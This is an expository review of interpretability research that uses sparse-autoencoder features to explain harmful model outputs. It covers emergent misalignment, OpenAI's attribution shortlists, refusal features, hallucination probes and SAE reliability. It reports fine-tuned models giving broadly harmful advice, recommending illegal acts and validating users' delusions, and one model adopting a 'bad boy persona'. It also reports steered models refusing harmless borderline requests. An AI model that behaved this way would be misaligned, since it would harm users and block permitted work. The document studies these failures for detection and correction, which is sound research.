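Much of the evidence about features behind harmful answers comes from models with emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on bad behaviour in one narrow area, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, these models also behave badly in unrelated areas. They are convenient to study because they misbehave often and researchers can compare them with a normal version of the same model. OpenAI's researchers used them to shortlist features, first by activation difference and later by attribution difference.

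### The activation-difference shortlist

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code. Wang and colleagues found that training on bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, and the subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect. Fine-tuning on the correct answers did not cause misalignment. They also produced the effect in a reasoning model, o3-mini, by training it through reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad answers.

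To look for the cause, they ran the original GPT-4o and the fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts. Using an SAE with 2.1 million features on a middle layer, they ranked the features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning. They tested each of the top 1,000 by steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream at every token while the model generates. For the most promising features, they adjusted the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. They then identified the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding them made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

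The strongest of the ten features is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others relate to sarcasm. The researchers propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its pre-training text. In their account, imitating a character who gives bad advice makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, so fine-tuning strengthens the imitation, including the character's other habits. Some misaligned versions of o3-mini fit this account, because their written reasoning refers to taking on a "bad boy persona".

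The features have different effects, which a single misalignment score does not distinguish. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase false statements, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce false statements.

The toxic persona feature is also a useful warning sign. The increase in its activation distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones without error. Its activation also rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although those models still scored 0% on the misalignment evaluation.

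However, a feature's rank by activation difference predicted its effect poorly. The toxic persona feature ranked 10th, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd. Activation difference was good enough to narrow 2.1 million features to 1,000, but a developer who steered with only the top 100 would have missed six of the ten.

Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively straightforward auditing case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, a grading model could detect it easily, and the models differed only by a short period of fine-tuning.

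Features whose activation fell after fine-tuning also contribute to misalignment. OpenAI steered misaligned models with the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen the most. The feature with the largest fall is most active on the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply, and adding it back reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in every misaligned model tested. But subtracting such features from the original model usually did little to make it misaligned. The post therefore describes them as protective, and the toxic persona and similar features as active drivers of misalignment.

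### Results from open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, from August 2026, repeated the activation-difference method on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. (The title refers to a later step, which traces features to web documents.) The researchers picked 126 features whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment or safety, choosing from the 200 that rose most for each of three subjects and from those that fell most. Steering with 25 of the 126 produced coherent misaligned answers. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning in any of the models.

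As a control, the researchers steered three of the models with 50 random features each, drawn from the same lists of most-changed features. The highest misalignment rate that a random feature reached without too much incoherence averaged between 0.06% and 0.20%, depending on the model, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. Rank by activation difference did not correlate with the effect of steering, so within the lists, the researchers found the useful features through their descriptions. They didn't steer with features outside the lists, so the ranking may still help find useful features in the whole dictionary.

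They also found that how strongly a feature induced misalignment did not predict how well subtracting it would remove misalignment. Subtracting the features that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B did not consistently realign the fine-tuned versions of those models. One explanation is that a model can misbehave for several reasons, and subtracting a feature only helps if that feature was one of them. A steering test on a normal model therefore can't show which feature caused a misaligned model's answers.

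### OpenAI's two case studies

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried to improve the shortlist by ranking features by attribution difference instead of activation difference.

Their first case study used the 35 pairs from the model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. They selected the 100 features with the largest attribution difference. The top feature's direction was close to the unembedding vector of "outrage", the second to that of "murdering" and the fourth to that of "fraudulent". Others near the top were close to "hypocrisy", "hacker" and "satan".

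The researchers then steered with each feature, subtracting it from the misaligned model to see if misalignment fell, and adding it to a separate model with no misaligned behaviour to see if misalignment appeared. GPT-5 graded the new answers using the rubric from Wang and colleagues. They also measured the typical range of effects from steering with random features. Many of the 100 features could steer a model towards or away from misalignment.

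In the second case study, a model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs in an undesirable way. Such a model might, for example, agree with a user who says their neighbours are sending them coded messages. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 148 pairs of undesirable and appropriate answers from this model and repeated the procedure. Again, many of the top 100 features could steer the misaligned model towards appropriate answers or an aligned model towards undesirable ones.

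For comparison, the researchers also steered with 100 features selected by activation difference between the misaligned and aligned models. In both case studies, the attribution shortlist contained more features that could steer the behaviour, and steering with its features changed the behaviour more on average, in both directions.

The size of the advantage is hard to judge. The post plots the features' effects, but its text doesn't give the number of effective features on each list or the average changes. It also omits confidence intervals for the averages, the number of answers sampled per feature and the steering strength. It doesn't discuss how much the top 100 would change with a different set of pairs. The first case had only 35 pairs, so a few unusual answers could have moved many features on or off the list.

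The post also does not report a held-out test, with features selected on some prompts and steered on others. If the same prompts were used for both, some of the features might matter only for those prompts. But the steering tests used newly sampled answers, and half of them used a different model, so the results are not circular. If the attribution scores had been mostly noise, the shortlisted features should have done no better than random ones.

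### Why the comparison doesn't isolate the score

The two shortlists differ in more than the formula that ranks the features:

| | Attribution difference | Activation difference |
|---|---|---|
| Models needed to make the list | The misaligned one | The misaligned one and an aligned one |
| What it compares | Two answers to the same prompt | Two models |
| Uses the grades of sampled answers | Yes | No |
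| Uses gradients | Yes | No |

Attribution difference could have performed better because gradients estimate causal effects, because pairs of answers isolate the behaviour better than a pair of models does, or because it had access to graded answers. To help separate these explanations, researchers could multiply each feature's attribution gradient by its change in activation between the two models. If this did as well as the original attribution score, the gradient would probably explain most of the advantage. The opposite combination, the difference in activation between two answers, would always be zero on their shared prompt.

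The cut-off also matters. Wang and colleagues steered with 1,000 features, and most of their ten strongest were outside the top 100. Limiting both lists to 100 features shows which list is better when few features are tested, but attribution's advantage might shrink with longer lists.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing evaluate attribution by steering, although they recommend the gradient alone for choosing features to steer with. A ranking by gradient difference alone might have done as well or better on this test, but the post doesn't include one.

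The test may also understate the score's success. Suppose fine-tuning has weakened a protective feature for practical advice, so that its activation on the prompt is below its average. Strengthening it would favour the acceptable answer. The feature would then get a positive score, like the "legal work" feature in the bank-robbery example, and could rank in the top 100. But the steering test on the misaligned model subtracts every feature on the list, and subtracting this one would make the model worse. The feature would count as a failure even though its score was correct. OpenAI's work on assistant features suggests that such cases are plausible.

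Despite these problems, the result is useful to a developer whose model gives both good and bad answers to the same prompts and who has time to steer with only 100 features. Attribution difference was the better way to choose those features in both cases.

### The "provocative" feature

The same feature had the largest attribution difference in both case studies. Of all the features on the two shortlists, it also produced the largest increases in misalignment (53%) and undesirable validation (40%) when used to steer a model. These are presumably percentage points, since the aligned model in the first case started with no misaligned behaviour, so a relative increase would make little sense.

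Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature. Its direction is close to the unembedding vectors of "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable", "utterly", "revolt" and "evil". In web text, it is most active on long political arguments and emotional public commentary. GPT-5 described the answers produced by steering with it as provocative, aggressive and incendiary.

This is the post's best evidence that attribution ranks are informative. If rank were unrelated to steering effect, the top feature on a list of 100 would have had a 1 in 100 chance of also being the strongest. However, the two case studies aren't fully independent evidence, because a feature that makes any model behave strangely could come out strongest in both.

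The shared feature's role in misalignment is less clear. Dupre la Tour and Mossing suggest that a single feature for provocative or over-the-top content can lead to both behaviours, an overlap they call surprising. Misaligned answers may often be dramatic ("Rob a bank!"), and a model that validates a delusion may do so enthusiastically. The feature could therefore help cause the intense style that both sets of bad answers share, and that style could lead to the harmful content. Alternatively, the graders may tend to mark down intense answers. Comparing pairs of acceptable answers, one calm and one emphatic, would help distinguish these possibilities. If the provocative feature also ranked first there, its score would reflect tone more than harm.

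The text reports how well the feature steers the model towards the bad behaviours, but not how well it steers the model away from them. In the open models, features that were good at causing misalignment were sometimes bad at removing it. The 53% figure therefore shows that the feature can produce misaligned answers, but it doesn't measure what share of the original model's misaligned answers depended on the feature.

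### Separate features for harm and refusal

Models should refuse many harmful requests, so a harmful answer may result from weak refusal features as well as strong harmful ones. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in the residual stream. Later studies used SAEs to identify which features contribute to refusal.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) asked whether models represent harm and refusal separately. They studied the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each layer, they took the ten features whose directions were most similar to the refusal direction. They used gradient attribution to estimate how much each feature affected the choice between "I", which starts many refusals, and a token that would start a compliant answer, and kept the 20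 with the highest scores.

Yeo and colleagues needed the first step because attribution over the whole dictionary often selected irrelevant features. The scores depended entirely on the two chosen tokens, but a refusal is a whole answer. Attribution alone was also much worse at finding features that control refusal. This is a point in favour of scoring whole completions, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing do, although Yeo and colleagues did not test that option.

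Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on the lists for all seven categories, and these became the refusal features. The remaining features were specific to some categories, and the researchers interpreted them as representing harmful concepts, such as violence or drugs.

Suppressing the harm features reduced the activation of the refusal features at the end of the prompt by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing 100 times as many random features reduced it by 5% and 19%. Suppressing the harm features also lowered the probability that the answer would start with "I" by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random features. This suggests that the models first detect a harmful concept and that this detection then activates more general refusal features.

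The two groups are named for how many categories share a feature, not for what the feature represents. A general feature for danger would probably appear in all seven categories and so count as a refusal feature. The random control is also weaker than its size suggests, because the intervention multiplied activations by a constant, which has no effect on the many features that are inactive on a given token. Random features about as active as the harm features would be a fairer control.

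### Concepts upstream of refusal

In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) studied the same process in Gemma-2-2B, but on requests that the model does not refuse. They wrote three harmless prompts that they considered borderline: how to develop a strategy for hugging a person, how to test the effect of a new bacterium in a laboratory, and how to get a client to pay for a service.

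For each prompt, they measured how far the activation at layer 15 pointed along the refusal direction. They then calculated the gradient of this measurement with respect to the activations at layer 5, took its dot product with each feature's direction, and summed the results over the prompt. Strengthening a feature with a high total would increase refusal.

The top features matched a dangerous reading of each harmless request. For the hugging prompt, they included features for sexual content, sexual violence and domination. For the laboratory prompt, they included death, infectious disease and apocalypse, and for the payment prompt, scams, hiding and fakes. Features at the other end of the hugging prompt's ranking included social gestures, farewells and greetings, which would make refusal less likely.

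Lee, Breck and Arditi then steered with several of the top features on the prompt tokens only. The model refused and gave reasons that matched each feature. With the scam feature, it answered the question about payment by saying that it would not explain how to scam people. With the infectious disease feature, it warned of a potentially dangerous pathogen. When they added the refusal direction instead, the refusals were more general.

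The matching reasons suggest that the features changed how the model represented the request rather than simply triggering a stock refusal. A commenter on the post objected that models often start to refuse and only then write a justification, so the wording of a refusal is weak evidence about its cause. The steering results are stronger evidence, but they cover one small model and three hand-written prompts. The researchers chose layer 5 arbitrarily and note that summing the gradients over the prompt can hide which word mattered.

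The method uses only the gradient, so it finds features that could cause a refusal. None of them did so on these prompts, because the model complied with all three. Lee, Breck and Arditi suspect that the method would work less well on prompts the model already refuses, where the gradient may be flat.

These results and those of Yeo and colleagues give a plausible account of how a topic leads a model to refuse. But neither study compares two answers to the same prompt, so neither shows why a model refuses a request in one sample and complies in the next.

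### Detecting factual errors with HalluSAE

A false answer is not necessarily harmful in Wang and colleagues' sense, but it allows a cleaner comparison because there is usually a correct token to compare with the wrong one. For HalluSAE, a system that predicts hallucinations (plausible but factually wrong answers), Chen and colleagues chose features by their contrastive direct contributions.

To choose which layers of Gemma-2-9B to use, the researchers measured in each layer the squared distance between an answer's feature activations and the average activations for true answers. The gap in this distance between false and true answers grew steadily from layer 23 and peaked at layer 35 (the layers are numbered 0 to 41). The researchers took the 100 features with the largest average contrastive scores in this range and trained a probe on them, a simple classifier that adds up weighted activations,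 to predict whether an answer was false.

They trained the probe on HaluEval, a set of 1,800 examples, and tested it on unseen examples from the same set and on 4,000 examples from another, TriviaQA. The table gives the AUC scores:

| Method | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| HaloScope, the best earlier method tested | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| HalluSAE's probe, features chosen by the wrong token only | 0.88 | 0.79 |
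| HalluSAE's probe, features chosen by the correct token only | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| HalluSAE's probe, random features | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Choosing features for this probe by their direct contributions clearly works better than choosing them at random. Subtracting the correct token's contribution helps on HaluEval, but on TriviaQA it improves the score by only 0.01 over using the wrong token alone. HalluSAE's lead over HaloScope also nearly disappears on that dataset. Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent, including HalluSAE's score on TriviaQA, which one analysis gives as 0.84, and the size of the training set, which the paper gives as both 1,440 and 1,260 examples.

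Chen and colleagues call the detection "causal" and write that the probe links the model's internal dynamics to its errors. A probe can't establish causation, because a feature can predict errors without causing them. For example, a feature might represent obscure historical figures. The model probably knows less about obscure people and makes more mistakes about them, so the feature would help a probe predict errors, but removing it would not give the model the missing facts.

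Chen and colleagues' comparison with random features has the same limitation. The large gap in accuracy shows only that the selected features contain more information about errors, although the paper argues that it is strong evidence of causal influence. Chen and colleagues also examined four features closely as further evidence. One is most active on answers that wrongly give the year as 1993, and all ten of its strongest examples are false answers. But they chose these four partly because the features' strongest examples were false answers, which largely explains why nearly all of those examples are false.

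The contrastive score is better evidence that the features cause the mistakes than an ordinary correlation would be, but the 6 to 18 layers above each feature could offset its direct contribution. To support the causal wording, the researchers would have to change the features and show that the model then makes fewer mistakes. The paper describes such interventions as a promising direction.

### Explaining failures on benchmarks

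Tan and colleagues asked how often attribution can explain models' mistakes on standard benchmarks. They first scored how much each input token contributed to the model's preference for the wrong token over its replacement. When these scores didn't explain the error, the researchers built an attribution graph of the model's internal states.

Most failures did not reach this stage because they had no usable pair of tokens. The counts of usable pairs below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

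| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 55 (21%) |
| GAIA2 | Agentic tasks | 300 | 51 (17%) |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 37 (41%) |
| EvalPlus | Coding | 270 | 53 (20%) |

On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the scores of the input tokens alone explained most of the usable cases. On MATH, a substantial fraction remained unexplained even with the graph. About 196 of the 926 failures had a usable pair, so the method could have explained at most 21% of them. This figure is low partly because the replacement token had to fix the answer, a strict requirement that ruled out some sensible choices.

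The most common explanation was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant part of the prompt. In one example, a user asked for a travel itinerary without any commas, and Qwen3-0.6B used a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against this choice, as it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B, but it had no such effect on the smaller model's score. In other cases, the model gave too much weight to an irrelevant token, such as a fragment of code that it then copied.

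The graphs helped in some cases where the input scores were unclear. One prompt told Qwen3-0.6B to repeat a request and then give its answer. The model repeated the request correctly, but then wrote "First" instead of the double angle brackets that should have opened the answer. The prompt contained strong evidence for both options. The graph showed that the brackets overtook "First" at layer 16, but "First" received several large contributions in later layers and finished 5.25 logits higher.

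Whether an explanation is convincing is partly subjective. Tan and colleagues analysed the scores by hand, and two of them checked the findings independently. Their masking experiment provides firmer evidence. Masking a few of the highest-scoring input tokens, about two on average, was enough to stop the model from preferring the wrong token. This supports explanations that attribute the error to a misleading token. It is a weaker test of the more common explanation, that the model neglected a word, because masking that word can't show that giving it more weight would have fixed the answer.

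They also ran two larger Qwen3 models on the smallest one's instruction-following failures to check whether attribution changes when a model improves. Where a larger model corrected the mistake, the instructions, the question and the answer so far all counted against the wrong token. Where it did not, the scores were almost the same as in the smallest model. This is what we would expect if the scores track something real about the decision, but some of the agreement is automatic because the scores explain the same logit difference that determines whether the mistake is corrected.

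In one mathematical failure, Qwen3-0.6B was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20 and had written "1.4". The next digit should have been 1, but the model chose 0. Knowing which words in the prompt influenced this digit doesn't explain how the calculation went wrong. Tan and colleagues think explaining the error would require tracing individual neurons, because their graphs add up the scores of all coordinates at each layer and position. They also suggest comparing phrases or whole reasoning steps, since some failures build up gradually and have no single wrong token.

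## How the feature dictionary and its labels affect the result

OpenAI's shortlists depended on the features in an SAE's dictionary. A second SAE, with a different size or random seed, would divide the same activations into different features. Attribution divides an effect among the features in the dictionary, so the scores would change even though the model and its answers stayed the same. People can also introduce errors when they name the features.

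### One contribution of 1.2 or four of 0.3

Suppose a dictionary has a single feature for crime, with an average attribution difference of 1.2, and the feature in 100th place scores 0.5. The crime feature is then in the top 100. A larger dictionary might instead have separate features for robbery, fraud, counterfeiting and drug dealing. If each is active on a different quarter of the prompts and scores 1.2 there, its average over all the prompts is 0.3. None of the four makes the top 100, although their averages still add up to 1.2.

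Scores based on projections, like Dupre la Tour and Mossing's, can have the opposite problem. Suppose the four new directions each have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the old crime direction, and both the activation and the gradient point along the old direction. Each new feature then scores 1.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.97, whether or not it is active in the SAE. The list has four entries for one cause, and their scores add up to 3.9.

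*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) measures an example of this splitting. Its SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features and were trained on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for the prefix "a" was active on 96% of examples starting with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048 features, the best feature for "a" was active on only 24% of them, because a separate "ab" feature had largely replaced it on those examples. The "ab" feature's direction was a mixture of about 0.85 parts "ab" to 0.36 parts "a", so its attribution score would include some of the effect of "a".

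The general feature for "a" came back in the largest dictionaries. The dip also disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many features per text as the largest ones, which suggests that too tight a limit on active features causes much of the splitting.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) found that an SAE can split a binary concept across many features. It also found that when two concepts both matter to a task, an SAE may learn only the one with the slightly larger magnitude. The other concept then gets no score of its own, however much it affects the answer.

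Adding up the scores of related features would restore the 1.2, but someone has to decide which features are related. A simpler precaution is to state how much of the total absolute attribution a shortlist covers. This can be done with counts like Elimadi's, which give the number of features needed to reach 50%, 80% or 90% of the total. Readers should have less confidence in a top-100 list that covers 20% of the total than in one that covers 80%.

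### The error term's own score

The SAE's error term can also affect the answer, and the same gradient gives it a score. Let $G$ be the gradient of the log ratio between the harmful and benign answers' probabilities. Subtracting the average activation from the SAE's equation removes the fixed bias, which leaves

$$G\cdot(a-\bar a) \;=\; \sum_i (f_i-\bar f_i)\,(G\cdot d_i) \;+\; G\cdot(\varepsilon-\bar\varepsilon)$$

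The left side estimates the effect of returning the whole activation to its average. On the right, the sum contains the features' scores, and the last term is the error's score, which takes one extra dot product per token to calculate. If the left side is 2.0 and the features' scores add up to 1.4, the error contributes 0.6. If no feature scores above 0.5, the error is then the largest single contributor, and a list of features alone would leave it out.

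Dupre la Tour and Mossing report no score for the error. Their projections include the error, so some of its effect ends up in the features' scores. Because the features' directions overlap, the scores don't add up to the left side of the equation.

The error is often a modest part of the activation. In *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026), an SAE with 50,000 features trained on OpenLLaMA-3B explained 86.4% of the variance. But the remaining 13.6% could account for much more or much less than 13.6% of a preference for the harmful answer, depending on how closely the error aligns with $G$.

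*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes two measures of the error's share in attribution graphs. The completeness score is the fraction of each node's incoming influence that comes from nodes other than errors, averaged over the graph. The replacement score is the fraction of influence from the input to the output that never passes through an error. Both scores depend on how many features are active, so a small error share does not guarantee that the dictionary is accurate. One type of transcoder had the worst reconstruction of the four tested but the second-best replacement score, which the paper attributes to its larger number of active features (452 per token, compared with 360 for two of the others).

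SAE errors change a model's output more than random errors do, but the comparison is probably unfair because a random vector points mostly in directions that the model hardly uses. Claflin replaced a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and found that the model's next-token probabilities shifted about three times as much as with random errors. Wes Gurnee had reported a ratio of 2 to 4.5 in 2024 and called SAE errors "pathological". *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites later work in which the gap disappears if the random error is replaced by the difference between two real activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) similarly found that the errors of ordinary SAEs had effects close to those of a better-matched random baseline.

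Engels and colleagues found stronger evidence that the errors have structure. Using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they showed that a linear function of the activation could predict between 15% and 72% of the error vector's variance on new tokens, whereas noise would be unpredictable. Larger SAEs also reconstructed the same tokens worst as smaller ones did. The researchers infer that SAEs miss large linear subspaces of the activations. If some of the missing directions relate to harm, the error's share could be higher for harmful completions than for ordinary text.

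A more specialised dictionary might reduce this share. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained on clinical text left smaller errors on such text than general-purpose SAEs did, and that those errors had less linear structure. Training an SAE on harmful and benign answers might help in the same way, but Nagilla and colleagues' study suggests that its features could end up tracking length and formatting.

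The error also changes when researchers intervene on a feature. In Li's experiments on verb forms, inserting the exact new feature values but keeping the old error gave predictions that were off by 0.269 logits on average, slightly worse than predicting no change. Updating the error as well reproduced the model's output almost perfectly.

### Would another SAE find the same features?

Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs do not find "canonical" features, meaning ones that every good SAE would find. According to the summary in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), their evidence is that features vary with dictionary size and that features from different dictionaries can be merged. If they are right, attribution scores are harder to interpret.

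Even SAEs of the same size differ if they are trained from different random seeds. Researchers commonly count two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that Paulo and Belrose found only about 30% of features matched in large SAEs by this standard. The SAE in that paper had only 15 features, and 93.3% of them matched between seeds.

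Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the second group but did not eliminate it.

The unstable features seem to matter less. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable features. Their descriptions also mention word fragments more often than those of stable features (39% compared with 11%). However, these are averages over ordinary text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that rare and context-specific features vary the most between seeds. A feature for planning a robbery is rare in ordinary text but could matter a lot to the few answers under study.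 The review recommends reporting how stable features are along with how well the SAE reconstructs activations.

Matching the model's output doesn't determine which features are right either. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trained SAEs to preserve the model's predictions instead of reconstructing its activations. SAEs trained this way from different seeds reached similar predictions with quite different features, while the features of ordinary SAEs agreed more across seeds.

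In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs recover true features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

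For real models, where nobody knows the true features, the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns stayed at or near random values throughout training. The restricted versions did nearly as well:

| Test | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
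| Editing the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results show that good scores on such tests can't establish that a dictionary contains the model's own units, but they don't show that ordinary SAE features are arbitrary. About half of the GPT-2 features reappeared in almost every run. If directions stayed near their random starting points, SAEs with different seeds would almost never match, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply.

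### Groups of features

The total score of a group of features can stay the same across SAEs even when the individual features change. Suppose two features span a plane, the activation in that plane is (2, 0) and the gradient is (0.6, 0). One SAE might use the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which get scores of 1.2 and 0. Another might use (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which get 0.6 each. The scores add up to 1.2 in both SAEs, even though no feature in one has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any feature in the other.

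Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. The unstable features of different SAEs spanned nearly the same space, even though their individual directions differed. In a simulation, they placed 20 true features in a single plane and gave each of 80 others its own direction. The 80 reappeared in almost every SAE, while the 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25.

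Total scores for such groups would be more reproducible than scores for single features, but they may be hard to interpret. In GPT-2, the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole activation space, so a developer would learn very little from finding that most of a harmful preference comes from this region. The smaller groups that people might name, such as "crime", need their own stability tests. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence does not show that every unstable feature arises this way.

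Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about single features. They assume that a model's representations are sparse sums of a fixed set of "atomic" features, and predict that larger SAEs keep the common features that smaller ones find and add rarer ones. About 70% of the directions in their 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. SAEs trained on different data shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components, the directions along which data varies most. These results come from embedding models and may not hold for the middle layers of a chatbot. The theory is also most reassuring about common features, and features specific to harmful answers may not be common.

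### Three labels for one feature

Dupre la Tour and Mossing interpreted their "provocative" feature by its output tokens, the texts that activate it and the results of steering. The label fits the angry tokens and the incendiary answers produced by steering better than it fits the political arguments in the activating texts. The output tokens also include "embrace" and "Whoever" alongside "outrage", so the label doesn't fit all of them equally well.

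The descriptions can differ because an SAE feature has two sets of weights, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) emphasises. The encoder weights determine when the feature is active, and the decoder weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. Activating texts show what the encoder detects, but output tokens and the effects of steering depend on the decoder. A feature could therefore detect political argument and make angry words more likely.

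Labels based on a feature's nearest output tokens can also differ from labels based on steering. Finding the nearest tokens skips all the later layers. Steering sends the feature's direction through those layers, often at a strength that never occurs naturally.

Many features have no clear output-token label. Liu and Deng checked whether a feature's top tokens were similar to one another and whether its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of features that passed rose from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. In Gemma-2-9B, it averaged 26% and was lowest in the middle layers. These shares depend on the thresholds they chose. Clear labels do predict an effect. Zeroing a feature that passed the test changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similarly strong features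 that failed.

To explain why a harmful answer became more likely, we need to know how the feature affects the output. Steering is therefore the most relevant of the three readings, because it includes the effects of the later layers. But it shows what the feature can do at high strength, which may differ from what it did at its natural strength on the original prompt.

A feature's activating texts help explain why it was active on a particular prompt. "I need money, and quick" is not a political argument, so if the provocative feature is active there, its label from web text describes only its strongest examples. Activating texts are little help in explaining a high projection score on a prompt where the SAE sets the feature to zero.

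### When a label fails on new text

Even an accurate description of the texts that activate a feature may not predict when it will be active. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In a Gemma 2 2B sparse autoencoder with about 1 million features, 1,347 of the features they tested had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth.

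Poor imitation doesn't explain why the new texts failed to activate a feature. People compared 62 of these texts with the feature's original examples, without knowing which were which, and judged 79% of the new texts indistinguishable from the originals. The figure for real activating texts was 83%.

Most features did well on this test, but average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with 1 million, about half as many as in OpenAI's dictionary. The true averages may be lower because these figures exclude features that were rarely active or needed more context than a short snippet. In the largest SAEs, 79% of features were excluded.

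One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" stays inactive because a more specific one, such as "algebra", is active instead. A feature labelled "crime" might likewise be inactive on a prompt about fraud. If attribution scores are based on SAE activations, the feature's score would then be close to zero, and a reader who trusted the label could wrongly conclude that the model's representation of crime played no part in the answer.

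A label can also be too narrow. In one of Peng and colleagues' smaller dictionaries, a feature is active on both mathematical transforms and questions about Autobots, the robots in the *Transformers* films. Someone who saw only the mathematical examples would misread the feature's score on a prompt about robots.

A convincing label does not show that a feature is real. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, although few of those features reappeared with another seed.

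## Testing attributions by ablation and steering

An attribution score predicts how a model's output would change if a feature were changed, and researchers can check the prediction by changing the feature and running the model again. In the money example, the desperation feature's attribution difference of 0.9 predicts that returning the feature to its average would lower the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities by 0.9. Researchers can change a feature in several ways, each of which tests something different, so a feature can pass one test and fail another.

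### What each intervention measures

| Intervention | What researchers change | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Set one feature to zero or its average | Did this output depend on the feature? |
| Steering | Add or subtract a multiple of the feature's direction | Can the feature produce or prevent the behaviour? |
| Patching | Copy the feature's activation from another run | Does the difference between the two runs in this feature matter? |
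| Group ablation | Ablate all the selected features together | Do they account for the preference? |

Ablation is the closest test of what the score predicts. Researchers can test the score of 0.9 directly by ablating the feature on the prompt and recalculating the probabilities of the same two answers. They can also sample new answers and count the harmful ones. If the model answers harmfully 20% of the time before ablation, the odds of a harmful answer are 0.25. If 0.9 is the average score over many of the model's own answers, ablation should reduce the odds to $0.25 \times e^{-0.9}$, or about 0.10, so the model would answer harmfully about 9% of the time.

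Steering can succeed with a feature that did not contribute to the original answer. The effect of ablation depends on how far the feature is from its average, but researchers choose the strength of steering. For instance, the violence feature was at its average on the money prompt, so its attribution score was zero. But if each unit of the feature raises the log ratio by 0.4, adding ten units multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by about 55.

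Subtracting a feature from a misbehaving model has the same problem. Subtracting ten units from the violence feature would push it far below its average and suppress harmful answers that it hadn't caused. OpenAI's steering results therefore show that many features on its attribution shortlist can control misalignment, but they don't show which features caused the answers in the original pairs.

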